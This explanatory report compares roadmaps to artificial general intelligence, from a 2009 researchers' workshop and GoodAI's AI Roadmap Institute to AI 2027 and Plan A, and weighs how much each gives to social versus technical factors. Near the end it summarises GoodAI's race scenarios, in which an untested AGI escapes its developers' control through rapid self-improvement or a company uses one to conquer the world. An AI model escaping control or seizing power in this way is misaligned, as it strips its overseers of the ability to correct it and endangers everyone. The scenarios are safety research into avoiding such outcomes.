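# Comparing roadmaps to artificial general intelligence, and the weight they give to social and technical factors

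## What a roadmap to AGI is, and what counts as a technical or a social factor

A roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a published account of the steps that lead from present AI to a system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Some roadmaps continue to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Roadmaps take different forms, including a list of skills for a machine to learn, a month-by-month story and a draft treaty. Money, law, company incentives and diplomacy all plausibly affect how fast AI improves, yet some roadmaps barely mention them, while others are almost entirely about them. The terms "AGI", "roadmap", "social" and "weight" are all rather loose, so comparing roadmaps on this point requires defining them first.

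### An unsettled destination

The working definition above, human level or better at most cognitive tasks, is close to Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare such company definitions and point out that "human" could mean the best person at a task, an average person, or someone picked at random.

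Definitions vary even more outside the companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight, from doing most paid work to causing a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The choice of definition greatly affects the predicted date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Part of the gap comes from the wording of the questions, and part from treating as one the three events that Sarma and colleagues separate: a capability first exists, then people put it to use, and later it changes the economy. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be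 right. The working definition concerns only the first event, so a system would satisfy it on the day it existed, even if nobody outside the company had heard of it.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) contains a more pointed complaint, that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each circulate a definition fitted to their own roadmap. If so, asking which company is closest to AGI is a poor question, since each has marked the finish line in a different place. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose team has written two of the best-known roadmaps, is untroubled by this. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and security, he called AGI a "deliberately vague term" and declined to argue about whether it had already arrived. (Rival definitions do give opposite verdicts on the same system, as a later section shows.)

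### Roadmapping as industry practises it

The word "roadmap" comes from a management technique. Phaal (2020), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, traces the technique to Motorola, which developed it in the 1970s to keep research in step with product plans. Motorola's first published roadmap was for car radios and looked ten years ahead. A technology roadmap is usually a chart with time running from left to right and several stacked layers. Markets and business drivers are at the top, followed by products, then technologies, and finally the research programmes, money and staff that the other layers require. Lines connect the layers. A technology is on the chart because a product needs it by a certain year, and the product is there because the company expects a market for it. An AGI roadmap that leaves out money and people therefore omits something that the standard industrial chart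 includes.

Companies usually draw these charts in workshops that bring commercial and technical staff together. Phaal reports a common view that drawing a chart matters more than the finished product, because it gets people from different departments to agree on priorities. Agreement can go too far, and Motorola required a "minority report" alongside the consensus.

The most influential example comes from the semiconductor industry. In 1991 American chip companies decided to set out where their technology had to go in a document of about 200 pages, and the first roadmap for the whole sector appeared the following year. From 1998 to 2015 experts from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States produced an international version. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has run its successor since 2016, and this roadmap looks fifteen years ahead, according to IEEE's *IRDS* page.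 Industry, government and academia all contribute, according to the trade publication Gazettabyte. Teams of specialists write the chapters. One chapter sets out what lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon, will have to achieve for future generations of chips. Others cover measurement, defects or devices that might one day replace today's transistors.

The roadmap's purpose is to coordinate the different firms that make the printing machines, materials and measuring instruments for chip production. A new generation of chips needs new versions of all three at about the same time, and a shared list of requirements lets each firm work towards the same target. Phaal credits the roadmap with speeding up innovation in the sector. It also covers more than devices. The 2024 edition of IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* has a chapter on the energy and fresh water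 that chip factories consume. The industry once treated this subject as a matter of social responsibility, but the editors now describe it as "mission critical".

Little of this carries over to AGI. The chip makers had an existing industry, a product they all understood and physical quantities to project. Phaal summarises a Dutch government study of 78 roadmapping initiatives, which found that such efforts start much more easily inside an existing body, such as an industry association, and need decision-makers involved from the beginning. AGI researchers have had no equivalent body, and they don't agree on the product. Phaal also complains that "so-called" roadmaps have proliferated which use the name but not the method. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, found a milder version of this problem in robotics, where authors placed milestones 5, 10 and 15 years out, seemingly by intuition,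 and seldom explained how. He knew of no detailed, explicit roadmap for AI at the time.

In *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) distinguish a loose map of milestones in the general direction of human-level AI (HLAI) from a directed graph, a network of arrows showing which advance leads to which. They wanted a directed graph. Most documents that people call AGI roadmaps would fail by that standard or by Motorola's, so this comparison uses the word "roadmap" in its looser, everyday sense.

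### Four kinds of AGI roadmap

The simplest kind of roadmap is an ordered list of skills. In a 2016 paper that Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues proposed training a machine in a simulated "kindergarten", where a scripted teacher sets tasks and rewards good answers. The machine would learn the basics of communication before it interacts with the real world.

A dated scenario is a narrative that assigns dates to events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and four co-authors, 2025) proceeds year by year and later month by month, and depicts AI companies automating their own research during 2027. A company plan is a developer's statement of what it intends to build and in what order, such as the published plans of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

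A policy plan sets out what governments should do about the technology. One example is *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released in July 2026. It describes year by year how the United States and China might delay superintelligence. Another is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes the text of an example treaty. The paper concedes that the treaty would give up America's lead in AI and impose costs on industry, but argues that a race would be worse.

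A prediction and a recommendation can look the same on the page, and critics need to know which they are reading. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* was his team's best guess, at each point, about what would happen next. *Plan A* is a recommendation, and it assumes that the American government follows its advice. Showing that Congress is unlikely to do so would not refute the claim that it should. But the recommendation also relies on predictions that could be wrong, including a forecast that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and a guess about how Beijing would behave. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains, the story assumes that America acts wisely, but its rivals still have to behave believably.

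Company plans are harder to classify, since a firm with enough money can help make its own forecast come true. The same is true of the semiconductor roadmap, and this report discusses the dispute over self-fulfilling roadmaps near the end. Brundage adds that a model of progress has uses besides prediction. Writing one down exposes its assumptions and may improve decisions today, even if every date in it turns out wrong.

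### Technical and social factors

A technical factor is something about the technology that speeds or slows progress, such as algorithms, data or the performance of chips. A social factor is something about people and institutions that does the same, such as investment, company incentives, law, treaties or public consent. Governance is only one kind of social factor. Computing power, which nearly every recent roadmap treats as the main driver of progress, does not fit neatly into either category.

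Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, work with effective compute: computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They estimate its growth from three yearly rates. The computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplied together,

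1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which they round down to a tenfold increase per year. They stress that each rate is uncertain. Still, the middle number is money. If spending stopped growing and the other two rates held, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of 11.25-fold, and a thousandfold increase would take a little over four and a half years instead of just under three. A change of mood among investors would do that, with no change in the technology.

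The other two numbers depend partly on social factors. Researchers need funding to develop better algorithms, and Brundage suggested measuring effort in AI by inputs such as funding, as analysts of clean energy have done. Spending, in turn, depends on the technology, because investors put in more when the models earn more. Before chips can be used in a data centre, someone has to raise the capital, find a site, secure the electricity and get permission to build. Genewein and colleagues list bottlenecks that could hold AI back, and they group investment, chips, supply chains, energy, rare earths and suitable locations for data centres in a single entry, so it is debatable whether that entry is technical or social.

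A rough way to classify a factor is to ask what would remove the obstacle. The factor is technical if a discovery or better engineering would remove it, and social if that would take a decision by investors, regulators, legislators or voters. A shortage of electricity counts as mixed, because either more efficient chips or quicker approval of power lines may relieve it. The test is imperfect, since money helps a little with almost any engineering problem, but it makes the reason for each classification explicit, so readers can disagree with it.

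### Four senses of weight

A roadmap may give social factors "a lot of weight" in one sense but not in another. The following sections use four senses, devised for this comparison, and apply the same four questions to every case.

| Sense | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the roadmap concerns social factors? | Of the seven bottlenecks that Genewein and colleagues list, one, deliberate slowdown, is plainly social. |
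| Timing | How far does the date move when a social factor changes? | In *Plan A*, government action moves superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. |
| Gating | Must a step wait for a social condition? | In *Plan A*, developers may train stronger models only as the US and China together raise a ceiling on capability. |
| Endpoint | Does the goal itself have a social definition? | Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. |

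Coverage is the easiest measure to count and probably the easiest to misread. The share of social factors in Genewein and colleagues' list doubles from one in seven to two in seven if we count the mixed entry about investment and energy as social. They also say in a footnote that legal and regulatory constraints will matter greatly but are beyond their scope. Thin coverage can therefore reflect a narrow scope as easily as a belief that law is unimportant.

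Estimating how a social change affects timing requires two forecasts, one with the change and one without. *Plan A* gives both dates, but most forecasts give only one. Sarma and colleagues think this is part of the reason officials make so little use of forecasts, and they ask for conditional forecasts that show how a timeline shifts under different investment or diplomatic choices.

A gate blocks progress until a condition is met, however long that takes, whereas a delay only postpones it. Investment can move a date by years without being a gate. In *Plan A*, the two governments stop in the mid-2030s at AI around the level of the most gifted humans, and continue only when they are confident of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Astral Codex Ten would let them wait until 2100 if necessary. The condition is partly technical, but it holds back development only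 because the two governments enforce it.

The $100 billion threshold, which Fletcher and Khan take from press reports of leaked documents, is an odd social endpoint because two companies could own identical machines and only the one with better sales would have AGI. Fletcher and Khan add that, under the partnership's terms, independent experts must verify any declaration of AGI, and that such a threshold may reward the parties for delaying the announcement.

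The cases begin with a 2009 workshop that tried to draw a shared roadmap and the AI Roadmap Institute, which the Prague company GoodAI ran from 2015 to 2018. They continue with *AI 2027*, the plans of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and *Plan A*, and end with two academic studies that treat social factors as part of the path, one of them by Fletcher and Khan. Together they cover all four kinds of roadmap, and their authors have very different stakes in the outcome. *AI 2027* and *Plan A* are particularly useful to compare because the same group wrote the first to predict and the second to recommend. Because the cases were selected for contrast rather than at random, they can show how widely the weight given to social factors varies, but not what is typical.

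## The 2009 workshop that tried to draw a shared roadmap

In October 2009, thirteen researchers who worked mainly on human-level AI met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to agree on a path to achieving it. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI", organised the meeting with Itamar Arel. Goertzel wanted a series of milestones along a single path so that researchers could measure their progress. The group produced a chart of milestones without a path connecting them.

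One participant described the meeting a week later in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The institute, a non-profit best known for promoting nanotechnology, had recently seen a roadmap for that field persuade people that the field's most ambitious goal was feasible. AGI researchers already believed in their goal, the participant wrote, but they needed milestones and a way to judge progress. The main problem was that nobody knew how intelligence works, or even whether it comes from a few powerful principles or a huge collection of unrelated tricks.

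### A chart modelled on childhood

Twelve authors published the workshop's results in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). They began with two lists from earlier work by John Laird and Robert Wray, which set out eight features that a test's tasks and surroundings should have and twelve requirements for the machine's design. For example, the surroundings must change and contain things the machine has never encountered, and the machine must take on new tasks without a programmer rewriting it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would fail this last requirement because it could only play chess.

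The roadmap also needed a starting point and an endpoint. The group took the endpoint from a test by Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, which requires machines to be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay. The starting point was harder to choose because each approach to AGI started from somewhere different. The group settled on human development from birth to adulthood as a neutral substitute, and drew a chart with two axes.

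The vertical axis comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided a child's development into four stages. Until about age two, infants learn to perceive and move, reaching for things and searching for hidden objects. From two to six, they can picture things in their minds and use language, but they can't yet combine these representations logically. Between six and adolescence, they master basic logic and number, and after that they learn to reason about hypothetical events.

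The horizontal axis comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children get from other people and from their culture. The left of its three divisions is internalisation, in which a child's thinking out loud gradually becomes silent thought. The middle division is the "zone of proximal development", which covers what a child can do with help from a parent or teacher but not alone. The right division is "tools of intellectual adaptation", such as the books and calculators that a culture hands down. A newborn belongs at the bottom left of the chart and a capable adult at the top right.

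A milestone's height on the chart means more than its horizontal position. The vertical axis uses Piaget's stages, which follow one another and have ages attached. The horizontal axis uses three ideas from Vygotsky. Adams and colleagues introduce these as concepts but then arrange them as if they were stages too, although a seven-year-old may well use a book and a teacher's help in the same lesson.

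The group placed seven "scenarios" on this chart. Here, a scenario is a test situation, with tasks, surroundings and rules for how the machine interacts with them, rather than a story about the future like *AI 2027*. The last column below follows Gruetzemacher and Paradice, who described the chart ten years after the workshop.

| Scenario | What the machine has to do | Level of development |
|---|---|---|
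| General video-game learning | Learn many different games, including some its developers have never seen, from the picture, sound and score | All levels |
| Preschool learning | Play, talk and solve problems in a real or virtual preschool | Lower middle |
| Scene and story comprehension | Turn a story into a film sequence, or describe a film in words | Lower middle to high |
| Reading comprehension | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass its tests | Middle to high |
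| School learning | Study with human students in a real high-school class | Middle to high, with more use of cultural tools |
| Wozniak's coffee test | Make coffee in a stranger's home | High |
| Nilsson's employment test | Do most of the tasks that people do for pay | Full human level |

The coffee test is the best known. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, had said in an interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the workshop's version, the robot knocks, explains itself to the householder, finds the kitchen, makes coffee to the householder's taste and serves it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The participant who proposed the test argued that cost would discourage cheating. A team could program most of the skills by hand, but building a coffee maker into the robot would be much cheaper,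 so the only economical approach is a robot that can learn household chores in general. This argument assumes that the team cares about cost, but a well-funded laboratory seeking publicity might not.

The group designed the school learning scenario to accommodate different kinds of research. The machine appears as an avatar on a large screen in the classroom. If it can't yet recognise speech or gestures, staff may do this for it without the students knowing. This lets researchers who work on reasoning begin before anyone has solved computer vision. Examiners would assess the machine's academic progress, how it approaches problems, how it gets on with the class and whether its presence affects the other students' learning.

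To turn scenarios into tests, Adams and colleagues listed 14 broad areas of human competence, including memory, planning and communication, and proposed creating tasks for each. In one preschool task, Sam sees Ben put a red ball in a red box and leaves the room. Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam returns, the machine must say where Sam thinks the ball is. Adams and colleagues thought that doing well on tasks from half of the areas, in several scenarios, would show very substantial progress. Covering 90% would suggest that a system was close to artificial general intelligence, though they admitted that this was only a rough guide.

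### "Social" as a skill

This roadmap often uses the word "social", always for something the machine must be able to do. The word is in the label of the horizontal axis, and social interaction is one of the 14 areas of competence, with cooperation, competition and relationships among its parts. A robot shows social skill in this sense if it responds appropriately after knocking on the wrong door. The word never refers to investment, law or public consent, so ranking roadmaps by how often they use it would wrongly put this one near the top for the weight it gives to social factors.

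The roadmap covers almost no social factors. No funder, company or regulator appears on the chart, and Adams and colleagues mention the study of social implications only as related work that a roadmap of capabilities would make easier. The chart has no dates, so it does not address timing, and no milestone depends on a social condition or on another milestone. The endpoint, Nilsson's test, concerns paid work but requires only that machines could do it, so the result would be the same in a country that barred them from every job.

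Adams and colleagues thought that, apart from the scientific difficulties, the greatest obstacle to progress was the lack of a common framework in which researchers could collaborate and compare results. This is a social factor, because researchers could remove the obstacle by deciding to. Although the chart contains only abilities, a social problem was a large part of the reason for drawing it.

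### Why no road resulted

The group could not agree on an order for the roadmap's milestones. Researchers who worked on robots that develop like infants, or on deep learning, often assumed that perception and movement must come before language. Those who worked with formal logic found it more natural to start with language and inference and add perception later. Adams and colleagues decided that any fixed order would favour some approaches over others and damage cooperation. They were also wary of a competition, because its organisers would have to decide which tasks come first too.

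Goertzel was blunter in two later books, from 2014 and 2016, which Gruetzemacher and Paradice draw on. Participants tended to advocate roadmaps that suited their own research, and the organisers struggled to get consensus on much. This is hardly surprising, because ordering the milestones to match a researcher's design makes that design look closest to the goal. Critics in 2026 make a similar complaint about companies' definitions of AGI. The disappointed organisers settled for comparing AGI to the peak of a mountain range, with many routes up and no way to tell from the bottom which is easiest. Goertzel later published a roadmap with Yu, *From here to AGI*, which starts from partly built "cognitive architectures", the kind of system Goertzel himself worked on.

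Rivalry may not be the whole explanation. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggest that milestones are hard to set because of the nature of general intelligence itself. A human-level system might need ten closely interacting components, and be badly impaired with eight and able to do hardly anything with six or seven. For any single task, a much simpler program built only for that task might also beat the six-component system. Every intermediate test would then favour specialised programs over partly built general ones. Goertzel and Wigmore call this "tricky cognitive synergy" and offer it as an unproven hypothesis.

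If they are right, a lack of impressive results along the way does not show that a project is on the wrong path. But a project on the wrong path would also lack impressive results, so the hypothesis can be used to defend a bad design as easily as a good one. Goertzel and Wigmore expected some people to suspect that they wanted to avoid testing their own software, and said they would celebrate if someone found a good measure. In the comments, the researcher Richard Loosemore proposed requiring a system to show, step by step, how it had learned a skill. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually.

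The hypothesis fits poorly with the percentages in the workshop's own article, which Goertzel co-wrote. A half-built AGI would show few of the 14 competences, while a machine that showed half of them might be a bundle of separate programs with a switch between them. Adams and colleagues knew of the second problem and hoped that tasks involving learning would reduce it. In a later survey in *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) still described measures of partial progress as "controversial and problematic". This probably made the rivalry harder to resolve, because without a trusted measure for comparing results, nobody had to drop an approach that had fallen behind.

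### From a chart to a network

In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Paradice re-examined the chart in light of later advances in AI. They estimated that progress in video-game playing had called 43.75% of it into question, and that language models raised the total to arguably more than half. They warned against treating these figures as realistic measures of progress towards human-level AI. The warning is justified because the percentages appear to be shares of the chart's area, and video games cover so much of it because the group drew that scenario across every level of development.

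They compared the chart with two later proposals. One was the Mikolov roadmap, with its simulated kindergarten, which they valued as the only description of a training process from start to finish, although it lacked concrete proposals for the harder tasks. The other was a 2017 paper by Brenden Lake and colleagues on machines that learn and think like people. It is a list of ingredients more than a roadmap, and the ingredients come in three groups:

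- Abilities that infants have very early, namely a grasp of how physical objects behave and an understanding that other people have thoughts and aims.
- Ways of learning a lot from few examples. The machine builds new ideas out of simpler parts, models causes, and uses earlier learning to speed up later learning.
- Fast inference, so that the machine can use its detailed models of the world quickly enough to act on them.

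Gruetzemacher and Paradice thought both papers were more technically useful than the 2009 chart, which offered only milestones. But the workshop was the only systematic group effort of the three. None of the three produced the directed graph that Gruetzemacher and Paradice wanted, and none, as they describe them, includes money or institutions.

Their remedy was scenario network mapping, a workshop technique that Dennis List developed in Australia in the 2000s. Conventional scenario planning usually handles two to eight possible futures, while List's technique typically handles 30 to 50. Its basic unit is the event tree, in which a central event is the trunk, the things that lead to it are the roots, and its possible outcomes are the branches. Participants join many of these trees into a network, and they can break any item down into smaller parts when it needs closer study.

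In *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapt the technique for 15 to 20 experts, who meet for four sessions. These total about 16 hours and can fit into two days.

1. The experts identify the technologies that drive current AI, list recent milestones for each and vote on them with stickers. For the most important, they make event trees out of sticky notes, with causes on the left and outcomes on the right, and connect the trees on a wall with ribbon.
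2. They describe different visions of how AGI might arrive, then split in two. The forward group starts from present technology and asks what will probably come next. The backward group starts from the visions of AGI and works back to what each would need. The experts merge duplicates and make event trees for the technologies that remain.
3. They connect the new trees to the old ones, vote on what matters most, and remove or combine the rest. Small groups fill the gaps between paths.
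4. After a final vote on the technologies, the experts add a second layer of milestones that would show when each technology had arrived.

A made-up example shows what might come out. The forward group begins with two existing technologies, language models and game-playing systems. It expects language models to lead to long-term memory, and expects both technologies to contribute to a "world model", an internal model that predicts what will happen next in the physical world. The backward group begins with a machine that could hold down an office job and concludes that it must be able to plan months ahead, for which it would need either long-term memory or a world model. Both groups have now named the same two intermediate technologies, so the facilitator merges the duplicates. The technology layer has six nodes, AGI included, and three routes:

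- language models → long-term memory → long-range planning → AGI
- language models → world model → long-range planning → AGI
- game-playing systems → world model → long-range planning → AGI

In the milestone layer, the experts might attach the coffee test to the world model and a three-month project without supervision to long-range planning. The graph improves on the 2009 chart by showing at a glance that every route passes through planning. If planning proves impossible, all three routes fail, whereas a failure of long-term memory closes only one. This assumes that either memory or a world model is enough for planning. If planning needs both, the arrows stay the same, but there are no longer three alternative routes, and a failure of memory blocks everything. A map of this kind would have to mark that difference, because ordinary arrows do not show it.

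The example contains no investors, companies or governments because of how Gruetzemacher and Paradice adapted List's technique. The original maps events. Its participants draw a map of stakeholders in the first session, and in the last they group the stakeholders and look for the worldviews behind the scenarios. The adapted version maps technologies and drops these exercises. Gruetzemacher and Paradice acknowledge that planners usually use such techniques to study things like economic factors and market forces, but argue that research on human-level AI is in a class of its own because it attempts to create an artificial mind. This argument supports mapping the technology in detail, but it hardly justifies leaving out the technology's funders.

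It is easy to add an event back to the example. Suppose a world model requires a training run so expensive that a company or government must first agree to fund it. "A funder agrees" becomes a node before the world model, and two of the three routes now pass through it. That node is a gate as this comparison uses the term, and List's original technique allows it.

Gruetzemacher and Paradice tried out their version in one development workshop with early-career AGI researchers. A large majority of the participants found the workshop very valuable, as industrial roadmappers would expect. But as of 2019 the full map did not exist. The only network in the paper is a generic illustration, and a complete manual was still to come. They end the paper by asking leading experts to help make the map. The closest existing example they could point to was a flow chart from GoodAI's AI Roadmap Institute,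 which was less technical than what they had in mind and showed a race between developers to build AGI first.

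## GoodAI's AI Roadmap Institute, 2015 to 2018

GoodAI is a Prague company that Marek Rosa, a video game developer, started in 2014 with $10 million of his own money. Its mission was to develop general AI "as fast as possible". In *GoodAI One Year Later*, from August 2016, Rosa (2016) suggested an independent institute to collect other people's roadmaps and, ideally, combine them into a single picture showing where they agree, where they differ and which steps still need research. GoodAI launched the AI Roadmap Institute that December at NIPS, a machine-learning conference in Barcelona. The institute seems to be the only body founded for this purpose. Within six months its focus had moved from the skills a machine must learn to the behaviour of the companies building general AI.

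### A roadmap made of skills

GoodAI had its own roadmap a year before it founded the AI Roadmap Institute. According to Rosa's *GoodAI – R&D Roadmap – Preview* (2015), the team took simple games such as Pong and Mastermind and worked out which abilities a program would need to learn them all. These included learning from a single example and learning new things without forgetting old ones. The team left language, reasoning and ethics for later versions.

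The November 2016 version came with a theory from *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016), which treats intelligence as a search for solutions to problems and defines a skill as anything that narrows the search. For example, a newborn told to get to the airport has far too many possible actions to try. If her parents first teach her to crawl, walk and open doors, the search becomes manageable, and the same skills will help with tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

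The roadmap is a partially ordered list of skills, in which some skills must come before others but not every pair has a fixed order. A child learns to crawl before she walks, for instance, but could learn about doors at either point. This requires less agreement than the single path that the 2009 workshop failed to find. GoodAI still needed a general sequence and, like the 2009 group, took its inspiration from Piaget.

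The full roadmap has three parts:

- The architecture part covers the skills that programmers build in, such as the capacity to acquire further skills gradually.
- The curriculum part covers the skills that the machine learns, and the order in which to teach them.
- The safety and futures part concerns the years before and after general AI arrives. Rosa listed politics, the economy, ethics and freedom among its subjects and assigned it to GoodAI's safety team.

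Rosa and Feyereisl also set out five stages of development. At stage 0, nobody has written any code. At stage 1, the machine has only its built-in skills, including a rudimentary ability to improve itself. During stage 2, it learns simple, general skills while a teacher corrects it with an error signal. By stage 3, it understands language well enough to receive most of its feedback through it, and it explores on its own. At stage 4, it can do as many tasks as most people, at least as accurately, and it keeps improving.

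A machine passes a milestone only if it builds on skills it already has. A program that plays excellent chess and can do nothing else has therefore not solved chess in GoodAI's sense. This rule would help with the problem Goertzel and Wigmore described, that narrow programs beat half-built general ones at every intermediate test. But Rosa and Feyereisl acknowledge that it also makes the work harder to share. GoodAI hoped to hand out the open problems on its list to other laboratories, and an outside researcher can hardly solve problem 12 "gradually" without a machine that has already solved the problems before it. They also worry that a curriculum can close off better solutions, just as a child who has learned to walk to the airport may never discover flying, even if flying is possible.

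### One representation for many roadmaps

Rosa and Feyereisl's *Consolidating the Search for General AI*, the paper that introduced the institute, proposes describing every roadmap in the same terms, whatever kind of machine the roadmap is for. The institute would restate each roadmap as skills, testable milestones, open problems and proposed solutions. It could then compare the roadmaps, mark where they branch or converge, and point researchers to the gaps.

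The common vocabulary was to come from GoodAI's own framework. Rosa and Feyereisl call the representation in their framework only one of many possible ones, and the institute was to find the best one. The choice of vocabulary still matters, because a list of skills acquired one after another would misdescribe the path if general intelligence emerges only when ten components interact, as Goertzel and Wigmore suspected.

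The paper's appendix contains a sample of the comparisons that Rosa and Feyereisl expected the institute to produce daily. It compares GoodAI's training environment, the School for AI, with CommAI, an environment based on *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni, 2015). CommAI is the simulated kindergarten with a scripted teacher that Gruetzemacher and Paradice later praised.

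CommAI places a learner on a grid with walls, water and objects such as apples, which it learns about only by sending and receiving text. The teacher first rewards it for repeating characters, then words, and then commands that work in the environment, such as an order to move. After that, the learner earns a reward only if the command succeeds, so repeating the order in front of a wall earns nothing. Once the learner has moved and looked until it locates an apple, the teacher tells it that this is called finding an apple. The teacher repeats the lesson with sequences of different lengths, because from one example the learner could conclude that the phrase means moving and looking exactly twice. Later the learner is taught to ask for directions, and eventually to read ordinary text on the internet.

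The table fills out the comparison from both groups' descriptions of their environments.

| | School for AI | CommAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine receives | A visual toy world with simplified physics, and some simple language | Text from the teacher and the environment |
| What it learns | General skills for understanding, exploring and solving problems | Following instructions, combining commands, asking for help, reading |
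| Order | From the world's most basic rules to its most complex; designers revise the curriculum after seeing results | Levels of rising difficulty, with no fixed order inside a level |
| Feedback | An error signal at first, later mostly language | A reward of 1 or −1, usually for a finished task, and rarer as the machine improves |
| What it leaves out | Specific facts, such as the name of a capital city | Sight and the other senses, at least initially |

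The appendix concentrates on the first row. Rosa and Feyereisl judged the two environments complementary, because nobody knew how much experience of the physical world a machine needs to understand language. They suspected that text-based tasks would be harder to rank by difficulty than visual patterns, and said that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet discussed this problem for CommAI. Mikolov and colleagues had in fact touched on it. They thought an objective order of difficulty would be hard to fix in advance, which was one reason they let the pupil find its own way through each level. They had also suggested adding images later, as streams of bits through the same channel.

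One of the two environments belonged to the people making the comparison, which may explain why they criticized only the other one. A more serious shortcoming is that the appendix compares features in prose but never converts the two curricula into a shared list of skills, which was the difficult part of the institute's plan. Neither curriculum resembled the training of the language models that later came to dominate the field. Those models began with huge amounts of ordinary text, which Mikolov and colleagues had reserved for a pupil that could already read.

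The two groups worked together a little. Baroni and colleagues thank three GoodAI researchers for feedback in the acknowledgements of *CommAI* (2017), a refinement of the original proposal. GoodAI used CommAI for the first round of its General AI Challenge, a series of contests with a $5 million prize fund. According to GoodAI's *Round results* page, the aim was an agent that reuses earlier skills to learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently, and performance on familiar tasks did not matter. The round directly tested the principle behind GoodAI's roadmap. The jury chose no winner and divided the $7,000 second prize among four finalists.

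### From skills to a race

According to GoodAI's *Events* page, the institute took part in a session in Berlin on 10 May 2017 about how to reach general AI quickly. Less than three weeks later, it held a workshop in Prague on how to keep developers from racing to build general AI.

In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) expected the first AGI to improve itself so quickly that nobody else could catch up. They reasoned that any developer who believed this would have an incentive to skip slow safety work and release its system first. Six people took part in the workshop: four from GoodAI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and Martin Holec from Masaryk University in Brno. None came from a government or from any of the large companies likely to be in the race.

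They used two kinds of chart. The first is a timeline that runs from top to bottom through a series of "states of affairs". The group surrounded each state with the actors who influence it most, their actions and the risk factors. The group's example covers the period before AGI exists. The second is a graph in which each node is a state of the world and each link is a decision by a company, a government or a rogue actor. GoodAI drew the example graph before the workshop, and it begins when an imaginary company, C1, builds the first AGI.

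The timeline helps a reader check that nobody important is missing, but it shows only one course of events. The graph shows alternatives, so a reader can ask which decision would have to change to reach a better outcome. Gruetzemacher and Paradice wanted a similar directed graph, but with arrows representing technical advances instead of choices.

Uncertainty about when AGI would arrive was an early problem for the roadmaps. Afanasjeva and colleagues ask what roadmap anyone could draw if AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within 15 years and a 75% chance of taking between 15 and 400. A plan for the first case concerns companies that already exist, but a plan for the second can assume almost nothing about who the developers will be. The actors will also disagree about the date, and their beliefs affect the race. If confident predictions keep failing, developers, investors and safety researchers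 may stop trusting one another, and then underestimate the danger when someone is close to building AGI.

The group also recommended mapping the same problem from several viewpoints, because a chart drawn around a company's dilemmas will show different risks from one drawn around a government's. When they considered the various actors' dilemmas, they often saw cooperation as the way to ease the race. They proposed that cooperation start with matters of little commercial importance, and suggested a free "AI safety helpline" that developers could use without revealing who they were or what they were building. They cautioned that some intuitive forms of cooperation might make AI less safe. They also hoped that open discussion would prevent excessive regulation.

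### Three futures for company C1

In September 2018 GoodAI published *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*, which gives a fuller account of C1's choices and contains three scenarios.

In the first, C1 has AGI while its rivals are still trying to build it. C1 gets nervous, deploys the system before testing it properly, and loses control. If the AGI improves itself too fast for its developers to keep up, the result is either doomsday or a kind of coexistence in which some people merge with the machine and others are left behind. If it improves more slowly, people have time to react. The AGI disrupts the economy, the groups it harms pressure its makers, and C1 joins a safety consortium that brings the system under control. The consortium can then rebuild it openly and safely.

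Developers in the second scenario take safety seriously but keep most of their research private. Some may begin to cooperate on minor safety questions and gradually build a global organisation, "United AI", whose members share algorithms and safety work. This also leads to a powerful and safe AGI. If the developers don't trust one another enough, they continue in secret. Several AGIs may then appear at about the same time, perhaps after a leak, and their owners either fight for control or settle into a stable balance like the one after the Second World War. If C1 instead keeps its monopoly, it might conquer the world, share the benefits, keep them for itself, or leave Earth to explore the universe without anyone noticing.

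In the third scenario, narrow AI spreads through the economy and AGI does not arrive suddenly. The developers of narrow AI form a safety consortium, which gives them practice in trusting one another before AGI exists, though companies that work only on AGI might stay outside it. As jobs disappear, governments raise more money to support the people affected, possibly through a universal basic income. When AGI eventually arrives, what follows depends on its creator's motives.

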